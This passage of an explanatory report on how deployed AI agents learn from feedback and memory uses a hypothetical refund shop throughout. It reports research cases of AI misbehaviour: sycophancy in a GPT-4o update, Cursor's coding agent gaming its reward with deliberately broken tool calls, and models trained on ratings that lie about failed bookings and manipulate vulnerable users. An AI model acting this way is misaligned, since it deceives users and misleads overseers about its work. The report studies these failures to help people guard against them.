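| Prompt only, by adding earlier attempts | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The last difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so the table gives little reason to add training when past attempts are already well selected. When the researchers selected past attempts less carefully, by including failed ones and keeping only the earliest, training helped more, raising the success rate from 43.5% to 49.8%.

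The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. An agent fixing bugs in a single code library can reuse what earlier attempts showed about where things are, but examples of old attacks may help much less against an attacker who keeps changing tactics. The training method also matters. Self-distillation, the best method in the *CLaaS* test, scored 27.1% here when used alone, slightly below the unchanged model. The weights-only result in the table comes from GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task (16 in this study). A shop can't process the same customer's refund 16 times to compare the results, so it would need a simulated customer. Both studies used small models and automatic grading.

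Adding past attempts to the prompt led the agent to stop looking up things it already knew, which saved time, but also to skip checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries. Adding GRPO brought many of these checks back, though Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the restored checks caused the higher scores. Still, a refund agent with a hundred routine refunds in its prompt might stop opening the gift-card ledger, and the shop could see this in the trace before any customer complained.

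A company can also use training to move written lessons into a model's weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models on two simple text-based puzzle games. A model wrote down lessons from its own attempts, then was trained to act as if those lessons were in its prompt. Success levelled off as the written lessons filled the prompt, but training raised it further and freed the space for new lessons. The method helps auditors by leaving a readable list of what the training was meant to teach, though the list doesn't show what the model actually learned.

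### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should keep learning after release if it still receives a reliable reward and its surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. They give four reasons why a fixed agent falls behind, each of which could apply to the shop:

- The agent's own actions change its surroundings. Customers may discover that asking a second time gets them a refund.
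- The surroundings change for other reasons, as when the shop adds a new payment method.
- The goals change, for example because the shop shortens its returns period.
- New situations arise that nobody anticipated, such as an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

One example is Lyft, which in 2021 began using a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft first tested it by switching repeatedly between the old and new methods in live use. The system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. This shows that continual learning can work at scale, but matching drivers with passengers gives a much clearer reward than deciding whether a refund was fair.

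Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation, but object that people outside the system decide when it happens. They would rather have the agent decide when and how to update itself. Auditors would then lose useful evidence, because a person who decides on an update can record a reason and take responsibility for it. Behdin and colleagues also recommend treating saved versions of a model as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", whereas an audit trail needs distinct versions that stay fixed. Their advice to monitor a learning agent constantly and keep a fallback version ready is easier to reconcile with an audit.

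The case for frozen weights rests largely on testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of updating a released model. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals refer to one exact set of weights, so after an update they describe a model no longer in use. Tablan and colleagues also cite the cost of training equipment and the risk that a model forgets other skills as it learns new ones.

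Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed agent isn't safe either, because it gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in. This is a good reason not to leave an agent unchanged for years, but the weights don't necessarily have to change. The shop could handle a new payment method or a shorter returns period by editing a rule the same day. The case for training is stronger when the lesson is hard to put into words, such as when Tab should show nothing, and there is enough feedback to learn it from.

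An old test report can become invalid for the whole agent even if the weights are frozen. In the banking study, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in one round and 23 in a later one with the same weights. A test of the agent with an empty memory would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour three rounds later.

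## When does feedback teach an agent the wrong thing?

Training on feedback makes an agent better at earning good feedback, which isn't always the same as doing good work. For example, a customer may give a high rating for a refund she wasn't owed. An agent trained on many such ratings can end up pleasing customers while making more mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

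OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies with several weighted reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

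The invented scores below show how this can happen. A user has described a risky business plan, and the model could reply in two ways.

| Reply | Primary signal | User rating | Total, with ratings weighted at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a flaw in the plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores lower than the honest one on the primary signal alone but higher once ratings count for 40% of the total, so training makes flattery more likely.

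OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to flatter was likely to pass.

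The only warning came from the expert testers who talk to each new model before release. Some felt this model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. It had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

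OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process:

- It will treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- It is adding tests for sycophancy to the checks before release.
- It will sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

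Letting testers' doubts block a launch addresses this failure most directly, because those doubts were the only sign of trouble. OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither post offers evidence that the changes work.

The bias in users' ratings extends beyond that update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by weakening their judgement, received a higher share of thumbs up than average. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how training magnifies such a bias. A reward model, which is trained to predict how people will rate a reply, tends to give higher scores to replies that agree with the user, and the model trained on those scores then agrees even more.

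### How Cursor's agent avoided bad scores

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the job better. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer, the coding agent that Cursor trains on programmers' reactions.

Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The training method would be expected to produce this behavior, because it makes failed ordinary attempts less likely and the alternatives, including invalid calls, more likely. With those examples discarded, nothing made invalid calls less likely.

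Suppose Composer attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 70. If it makes a broken tool call on 20 of the 30 tasks it would have failed, Cursor's data leave out those 20 tasks. The success rate then rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 of 80), although no more users get what they asked for. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Its post doesn't explain how it noticed the broken calls.

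The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward function never penalised asking too many questions. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate, which would otherwise have fallen sharply.

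If a shop rewarded its refund agent only for conversations the agent finished by itself, the agent might learn to hand difficult customers to staff. The shop would need to count those handovers as well as the agent's ratings.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent isn't helping. It adds that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want. A programmer who needs an edit will probably notice if the agent asks a question instead, but a customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed has no reason to complain, and many ChatGPT users liked the model's flattery.

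A more cautious option is to keep users' reactions out of the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta based the main reward on comparisons by trained annotators because users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. It tried predicting five kinds of reaction but kept only two, whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and used these predictions only to select training examples. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement. A company can therefore increase engagement without rewarding a model directly for users' reactions. But engagement was Meta's goal, and the tests don't show whether users were better off.

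*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours over different periods instead of a single positive reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour the model is exploiting and reward or penalise it separately. The shop could predict both the rating after a conversation and whether the customer will make another doubtful claim within three months.

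### When an agent changes the data it learns from

A refund agent can go wrong even if every customer rates it honestly, because its decisions change what customers ask for. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

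Their retraining rule fits each new version to the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θ is the model's settings, ℓ is the loss (a score for how badly the model does), and D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results from using version t. The rule gives the settings with the lowest average loss on those data. A stable point is a version that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces.

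As an invented example, suppose the shop wants its agent to satisfy customers with doubtful refund requests without paying more than it has to. Let θ be the share of these requests that the agent grants, and y the share of these customers who would complain if refused. The shop's loss each month is:

(y − θ)² + 0.2y

The first part is the cost of granting too few requests, which leaves customers unhappy, or too many, which wastes money. The second is the cost of dealing with customers who expect a refund. Customers hear how others fared, so generosity raises expectations:

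y = 0.3 + 0.5θ

Retraining takes last month's y as fixed. Nothing the agent does can then change the second cost, so the best choice is simply θ = y. If the agent starts by refusing every doubtful request, the results are:

| Month | Requests granted | Customers who would complain if refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Eventually | 60% | 60% |

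At 60%, the agent's decisions match customers' expectations exactly and retraining changes nothing, so the agent appears to have finished learning. The loss is 0.12. If the shop held the rate at 40%, half the customers would expect a refund and the loss would be only 0.11. Retraining can't reach this better policy, because retraining on data from a month at 40% would move the rate to 50%, and later rounds would bring it back towards 60%. The difference between the two losses would be larger if expectations cost the shop more.

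Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. In the refund example, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so the condition holds. The distance to the stable point halves each month, from 60 percentage points to 30, 15 and 7.5.

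If customers react more strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A shop could see the same pattern if a month of granting every claim attracted so many false ones that the data favoured refusing them all, and a month of refusals then drove the false claimants away.

They also prove that a stable point is at most 2Lε/γ from the best one, where L measures how steeply the loss changes with the data. In the refund example this limit is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it rules out very little. The guarantee is useful mainly when customers barely react.

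The theory also assumes that the same version always produces the same data, but customers remember how earlier versions treated them. The convergence proof applies only when the loss has a simple bowl shape, and the loss of a large neural network generally doesn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the theory by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal settings.

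To escape a bad stable point, the shop has to learn how customers respond to different policies, which it can't do by retraining on the latest month's ratings. It could instead grant 40% of doubtful requests in one region and 60% in another for several months, then compare the total costs. The comparison would fail if customers in the two regions shared their experiences.

### Learning to manipulate users

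A model can also learn to influence the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users. After each round, they updated the model using good and bad ratings, then collected new conversations with it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training.

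One test closely resembles the work of a refund agent. A user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error, so the trained agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more information as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

In another test, the model talked to users about personal problems such as substance abuse. Only 2% of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from background information about their character, and it encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An overall average or a small random sample could easily miss harm that affects one user in 50.

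Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed standard safety examples into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking test it stopped the agent from lying about successful bookings, and the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead.

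An audit trail also helps catch lies about completed work, because the harness records failed tool calls. If the agent claimed that a refund was complete when the payment system had returned an error, the shop could ignore a good rating for that conversation. An agent that talked a customer out of her claim before calling any tool would be harder to catch, because staff would have to read conversations in which customers gave up, including those with good ratings.

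Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the study's users were simulated and that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. The training also gave the model clues about which users were vulnerable, although the model still targeted those users when they weren't described as gullible. The researchers found similar behaviour in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The results show that this kind of training can teach manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial agents.

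*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained models to satisfy a mix of users, some of whom wanted validation even when they were at fault. When the model had information about what each user wanted, it targeted those who wanted validation, much as in the 2024 study. When that information was hidden, the model became more likely to endorse everyone. Hiding customers' traits from a refund agent could therefore prevent targeting but make the agent too lenient with all customers.

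### One good rating can change many refunds

These failures came from changing a model's weights, but an agent with fixed weights can also learn the wrong thing from its memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings they received. The agent handled 100 rounds of conversations and received ten test requests after every tenth round.

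In one simulation, the agent's behaviour stayed stable at first, then suddenly became much worse at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A single simulation with only ten test requests at a time can't show how often one rating has such an effect, but it shows why the shop should record the rating behind each stored lesson as well as the lesson.

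Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of memories recording past actions and their ratings. In over 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even though it now harmed the user or the company. Without the memories, none of the models did so. The researchers had chosen memories that pointed towards the wrong action, so an ordinary store of past conversations would probably cause fewer failures.

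Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals. A coding agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%.

The proposed remedy was to instruct agents to treat memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently each time. In the tests with past ratings, this cut the share of harmful responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9%, still far below its original level. A refund agent therefore needs a firmer limit, such as a payment system that checks eligibility regardless of what the agent remembers.

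Outdated notes cause similar mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted notes kept the agents accurate. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, it should mark notes about the old period as invalid and keep copies in the audit trail, where the agent can't retrieve them.

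### Merged notes that lose their limits

Merging notes can also remove the limits on how an agent may use a claim, as in the earlier example of the customer who said a manager had promised her a refund. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They measured it with 350 pairs of conversations based on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came directly from the user and in the other from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as an outside document. A true claim may still not permit the action. For example, a delivery company's record of a customer's new address doesn't mean she has asked the shop to change her account.

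Their test, mentioned earlier, paired seven models with seven ways of writing memories, and 48 of the 49 combinations failed at least once. On average, the agent stored an unauthorised claim as if it had authority in 17.8% of cases, and the highest rate for any combination was 44.3%. In 74% of cases, it didn't store the claim at all. The one combination that never failed stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so it wasn't necessarily safer.

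Agents then received notes that no longer showed their source and were asked to carry out a later task. They took the prohibited action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and the correct action in 49.4% of the authorised ones. The rates are almost equal because nothing in the notes distinguished authorised cases from unauthorised ones.

| Memory given to the agent | Prohibited actions taken | Authorised actions completed |
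|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Same claim, with a general warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The general warning made agents take both prohibited and authorised actions less often, which would leave more legitimate requests unfinished. The labels blocked most prohibited actions while allowing the authorised ones.

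The labels in the table were correct by design, so Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system in which a model assigned the labels. Prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and completed authorised actions went from 139 to 140. With only 350 attempts, the true rate of prohibited actions could still be close to 1%, even for tasks exactly like these. The test also used only one combination of models, chosen because it had done well in earlier tests.

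The labels can't recover claims that the agent never stored, which is one reason it completed only 40% of the authorised actions. For the promised refund, a label could record that the claim came from the customer. The payment system could then require the manager's approval, even if a later note stated the claim as fact.

### When the record becomes the target

Training an agent on a record also weakens that record as independent evidence of how well the agent works. Suppose 10% of the refund agent's decisions are wrong, and 80% of customers give a good rating after a correct decision and 40% after a wrong one. The shop then trains the agent on these ratings, and the agent learns a warmer tone that raises the figures to 85% and 75% without correcting any decisions.

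| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10% | 10% |
| Good ratings overall | 76% | 84% |
| Wrong decisions among those with bad ratings | 25% | 16% |

The shop would see an improvement that hadn't happened. Staff who read badly rated conversations to look for mistakes would also find fewer mistakes per conversation.

Other parts of the record can lose value in the same way. If the shop rewards the agent for cases marked as resolved, and the agent sets that mark, the mark will become a less and less reliable sign that customers got their money. The agent would find it harder to influence entries copied from the payment system, but Cursor's broken tool calls show that an agent can also exploit how a company turns accurate records into rewards. More generally, training against a monitor can make its signal less informative.

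A record can become less reliable even if nobody trains on it directly. Williams and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a model trained on users' ratings. The training hadn't included such reasoning, yet it consistently justified the behaviour that had earned good ratings, usually by presenting harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor who relied on that reasoning could mistake manipulation for concern for the user.

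Companies also train models on text that earlier versions produced, which can turn a small habit into a lasting one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins and similar creatures more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. A reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality favoured replies that mentioned them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The habit then spread to replies without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data used to train GPT-5.5.

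OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex's prompt. This habit was mostly harmless. A refund agent could pass on a more expensive one, such as offering store credit too readily, if the shop trained each new version on the previous version's highest-rated conversations.

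One remedy is to keep some evidence out of training. Meta used one preference model to guide training and added a second when evaluating the results, partly to limit reward hacking. But both models learned from the same annotator comparisons, so they may share some errors. The shop could have staff check a random sample of refunds against the payment records each week and never use their verdicts as rewards. If it later wanted to train on those cases, it would need a fresh sample for evaluation.

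The audit trail should also show when each measure became part of the reward. Otherwise an auditor could take the rise in good ratings from 76% to 84% as evidence that the agent was making better decisions.

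## How can a change be tested before it becomes permanent?

An agent that has learned from misleading ratings may propose harmful updates, and it judges them poorly because the same ratings shaped its idea of a good result. A common safeguard is to let the agent propose updates but have something outside the agent decide whether to keep them. An admission gate makes this decision. For example, the shop's gift-card rule had to pass a replay of 700 stored cases.

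The agent must also have no control over the test. If the refund agent could choose the cases or grade the results, it might pass a bad rule for the same reason it proposed it. The gate must also be able to block an update. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a tool that compares versions and scores their risk but leaves enforcing the release decision to somebody else. If the shop's harness loads a new rule regardless of the result, the test can't keep a bad rule out.

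### A gate for rules the agent writes itself

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues built such a gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. Their harness posts a notice when the agent's scores are bad, and the agent can respond by writing itself a provisional rule. They call the four stages detect, notice, heal and validate.

To detect problems, a service scores each turn from 0 to 1 for progress and coherence. It reports a stall if ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 and the best score is still below 0.5. It reports a regression if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best so far. It then looks for a specific failure, such as a wrong tool call, and saves the session for replay if it finds one.

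In each test, the gate replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases. It keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- The score that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session.
- No score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

The second condition takes precedence, so a large gain can't make up for a loss. For example, the gate would reject a rule that raises the score for a failed split payment from 0.4 to 0.9 but lowers the score for an ordinary refund from 0.95 to 0.85.

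When a session can't be replayed, for example because the test would have to rebuild a whole computer environment, the gate runs a forward trial over the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. This test is much weaker because it has no protected cases. If there is no earlier history, the gate also uses 100% as the previous failure rate, so one session without the failure is enough for the rule to pass. A useless rule aimed at a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would then pass seven times out of eight.

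Two rules can each pass alone and still conflict, so the harness also replays all its stored sessions with every active rule applied. This check fails if any score drops by 0.05 or more.

### What the gate stopped

Tayebati and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the harness in 16 matched pairs, using four models on app-based, command-line and customer-service tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244 of them. It rejected 383 based on replay. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure they were written for but damaged a protected case, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have kept them.

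That is good evidence that fixing one case often isn't enough, but the 55% could be too high or too low. Two protected cases are so few that they can easily miss a problem. The first draft of the shop's gift-card rule stalled 12 of 500 protected refunds, and a gate that replayed two of those 500 at random would have caught the problem only about 5% of the time. The harness also saves a session only if something in it went wrong, so its protected cases are the parts that went right in those sessions, and a refund that the agent handled perfectly would never be included.

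Chance could also make a harmless rule look damaging. With five sessions and four scores for each, the gate makes up to 20 comparisons and rejects the rule if a single score drops. If each score had a 5% chance of dropping enough at random to trigger rejection, independently of the others, the gate would reject up to 64% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. The models that score sessions can also be wrong. During development, 14% of a sample of their explanations counted the use of the harness's own tools as the agent's fault, until the researchers instructed the models to ignore these calls.

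The gate used replay to decide only about 800 of the 2,306 proposals and the forward trial to decide the rest. As a result, about two-thirds of the rules that became permanent had not been tested on a protected case when the gate admitted them. In the four runs that could use only the forward trial, the gate retired no rules.

### Did the agents get better?

Task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In the largest comparison, with 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Higher scores in all 16 pairs would be very unlikely if the harness made no difference, even allowing for the pairs that share tasks, so the harness probably helps a little.

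This doesn't show that the gate helps, because the comparison was between an agent with the whole harness and an agent with none of it. The researchers didn't test the gate against a harness that keeps every rule immediately, which would have isolated the gate's effect. *VACE* (2026) comes closer. It alternates between training a model and revising its harness, and uses a validation test to decide whether to accept each revision. It achieved higher average test scores on two benchmarks than a method without such a test.

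Testing rules one at a time also failed to prevent a gradual decline. On one set of tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.017 above the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the run and 0.016 below it in the last. Meanwhile, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or crowded the prompt. The test of all active rules checks for a drop of 0.05 in a stored case. It missed this decline, probably because the losses were small and spread over many tasks.

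The harness raised total spending to 1.72 times the original and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent waited for each turn to be scored. A customer would notice these delays, so the shop would do better to score conversations afterwards and test new rules overnight.

### How many cases does a decision need?

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a much stricter procedure, called Evidence-Governed Evolution. Before the test, the company freezes the proposed version and decides what to measure and how large a gain or loss matters. It then draws fresh cases that nobody used to develop the update. The new version must meet three requirements:

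- It improves on the current version by a set amount on at least one main goal.
- It isn't worse than a fixed reference version by more than a set amount on any protected ability.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on its permissions, whatever its other scores.

The number of cases follows from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the shop runs the old and new versions on the same n cases and scores each result from 0 to 1. The difference between the two scores then lies between −1 and 1. If the cases are independent, the chance that the average difference overstates the true one by e or more is at most:

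exp(−ne²/2)

The shop wants this chance to be no larger than a. Setting exp(−ne²/2) ≤ a and solving for n gives:

n ≥ 2 ln(1/a) / e²

A margin of e = 0.05 and an error chance of a = 0.05 require 2 × 3.00 / 0.0025, or about 2,400 pairs. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

With five replays, the margin at the same error chance is about 1.09, so even if all five sessions went from complete failure to complete success, this formula couldn't establish that the new rule helps on average. Five replays can still show that a rule fixes the failures replayed, but they are very weak evidence of its effect on the next 10,000 conversations.

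The 2,400 figure covers the worst case, in which the scores differ as much as possible, but most updates change few results. If a new rule changes the outcome of only 10% of refunds, a common normal approximation requires about 110 pairs (1.645² × 0.1 / 0.05²). Lonkar also notes that formulas using the measured variation can require fewer cases. The shop's 700 stored cases may therefore be enough to test a narrow change, but not one that affects every conversation.

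An average can also hide an important fault. The first draft of the gift-card rule stalled 2.4% of the protected refunds, so a gate that tolerated a loss of five percentage points could have passed it. Staff rejected the draft because they saw that the 12 failures had the same cause. A gate should therefore list the cases that changed as well as calculate the average.

### Checking the evaluator

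A precise measurement is of little use if the evaluator is wrong. If a language model scores a new version of the refund agent ten points higher than the old one, but staff who check the payment records find an improvement of only two points, the model has overstated the gain by eight.

In Lonkar's procedure, the company estimates this overstatement for each proposed version by scoring a separate sample with both its usual evaluator and a more trustworthy reference, such as a program that checks the result or a panel of people. It then subtracts a cautious estimate of the overstatement from the measured gain. Each version needs a new sample because an update can change the agent's style, and therefore the size of the overstatement.

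Lonkar tested the idea in a simulation with 3,000 series of ten proposed updates. When the evaluator overstated scores by 0.25, a gate without this correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 series, while the corrected gate accepted none. But in another simulation, where the calibration cases weren't typical and showed an overstatement of only 0.05, the corrected gate accepted a harmful update in every series.

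These numbers came from simulations. Lonkar tested no real agent and acknowledges that such a test is still necessary. The method could also require too many cases and too much staff time to be practical. His planning example assumes three measures, a true effect 0.1 better than required, and at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance over the whole series. The first update then needs 16,913 ordinary comparisons and 67,651 calibration cases for each measure. The shop makes three updates a week, and if staff took four minutes to judge both versions of a case, calibrating one measure for the first update would take about 4,500 hours.

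If a program can check every result against the payment records, the shop can use that program as its evaluator and skip calibration. For qualities such as politeness, it could settle for a weaker check. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe how the financial company Nubank trusts an automated judge only after its raters agree well enough with each other. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

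κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a judge and a staff member each mark 90% of conversations as good and agree on 90% of all conversations. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high agreement.

### Keeping small losses from adding up

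If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, 30 updates could lower performance by 30 points without any of them failing a test. Comparing every update with the version the company first assessed prevents this, but the company will eventually have to replace that version as it becomes outdated, and small losses could then accumulate again.

Lonkar's solution is to test each new reference against the previous one. Let ρₖ be the loss allowed at the kth replacement and ε the loss allowed between the latest reference and the version in use. After K replacements, the total loss compared with the original reference is at most:

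ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{K−1}

If the shop replaces its reference four times a year and allows a loss of one point each time, plus two points for the current version, then after a year the agent can be at most six points worse than at the start. This limit holds only if no test gives a false result, and the procedure caps the chance of one. It also covers only the abilities the shop measures, on the same mix of cases. If half of all refunds start to involve gift cards, the shop can no longer add the earlier results to later ones to get this limit.

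An auditor could then see how much loss the company had allowed since its first assessment and who had agreed to each change of reference.

### Trying an update on live work

Stored cases can't include a payment method that the shop introduced yesterday, so a company can try an update on live work, first as a shadow run and then as a canary release.

In a shadow run, the new version receives the same requests as the current one, but the harness only records its decisions. The harness must block its payments and messages, or customers would get two refunds. In a canary release, the new version acts on its decisions, but only for a small share of customers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends also testing the rollback procedure and the monitoring before full release.

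| Test | Which version acts | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Neither | Known failures and damage to protected cases | Situations missing from the stored cases |
| Shadow run | The current one | Different decisions on today's requests | How customers respond to the new version |
| Canary release | The new one, for a few customers | Real reactions and problems under normal load | Rare faults and harm that takes time to appear |

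*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested shadow runs on upgrades to a simulated robot arm, some with planted faults. Shadow runs caught 40% of the problems detected before activation. Isolated tests had missed that 40%, which included problems with repeated retries that appeared only with live timing. The share depends on the planted faults, so it may be very different for a refund agent.

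Shadow runs also suit some decisions better than others. The shop can compare the two versions' decisions to pay or refuse a refund. But the customer talks only to the current version, so if the new version would have asked her a question, the shop has to guess her answer and the rest of the conversation.

A canary release supplies the missing answers, at some risk to customers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt for 24–48 hours. The shop tested its gift-card rule in a similar way, on 5% of conversations for two days. At 10,000 conversations a day, the test covered 1,000 conversations. If an update causes a fault in one conversation in 1,000, a canary of that size has a 63% chance of including at least one fault.

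Somebody still has to notice the fault before every customer has the new version. The coffee-machine customer took two days to complain, so a complaint about a fault on the second day of the canary might arrive too late. After the canary, the shop should wait at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive, or check the canary's refunds against the payment records straight away.

The shop also needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop the canary and who may stop it, as Lonkar recommends. The new version must not change during the canary, or the shop would be watching a version it never tested. An agent that saves notes in memory would change in its first conversation, so the shop could turn off new notes for the canary's customers or store those notes separately until the test ends.

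Nubank has tested versions of five customer-service agents offline, moving a version to live A/B tests only if its offline results are stable or better. Gupta and colleagues report that the agent for card deliveries improved on earlier versions by 37 percentage points in a customer-satisfaction measure and by 29 points in the share of requests solved without staff. They also found a strong correlation between offline scores and live results. This is the company's own account of its successes, and it doesn't show how much the testing contributed to the gains.

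Careful testing can still miss a fault. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's messages passed weeks of internal testing before release, according to InfoQ. A live test can also miss one if it relies on the same signal as training, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did with user ratings.

### Putting a person in charge of approval

Some updates need a decision about what the business wants, which no test can make. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe a system from Google Cloud in which an expert on the business proposes and approves each correction. Their example agent processes invoices. An update goes through five steps:

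1. The expert looks at a case the agent got wrong and explains the problem in ordinary language.
2. A language model turns the explanation into a rule with exact conditions, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts.
3. Ordinary code checks the rule's format and confirms that it matches the expert's case.
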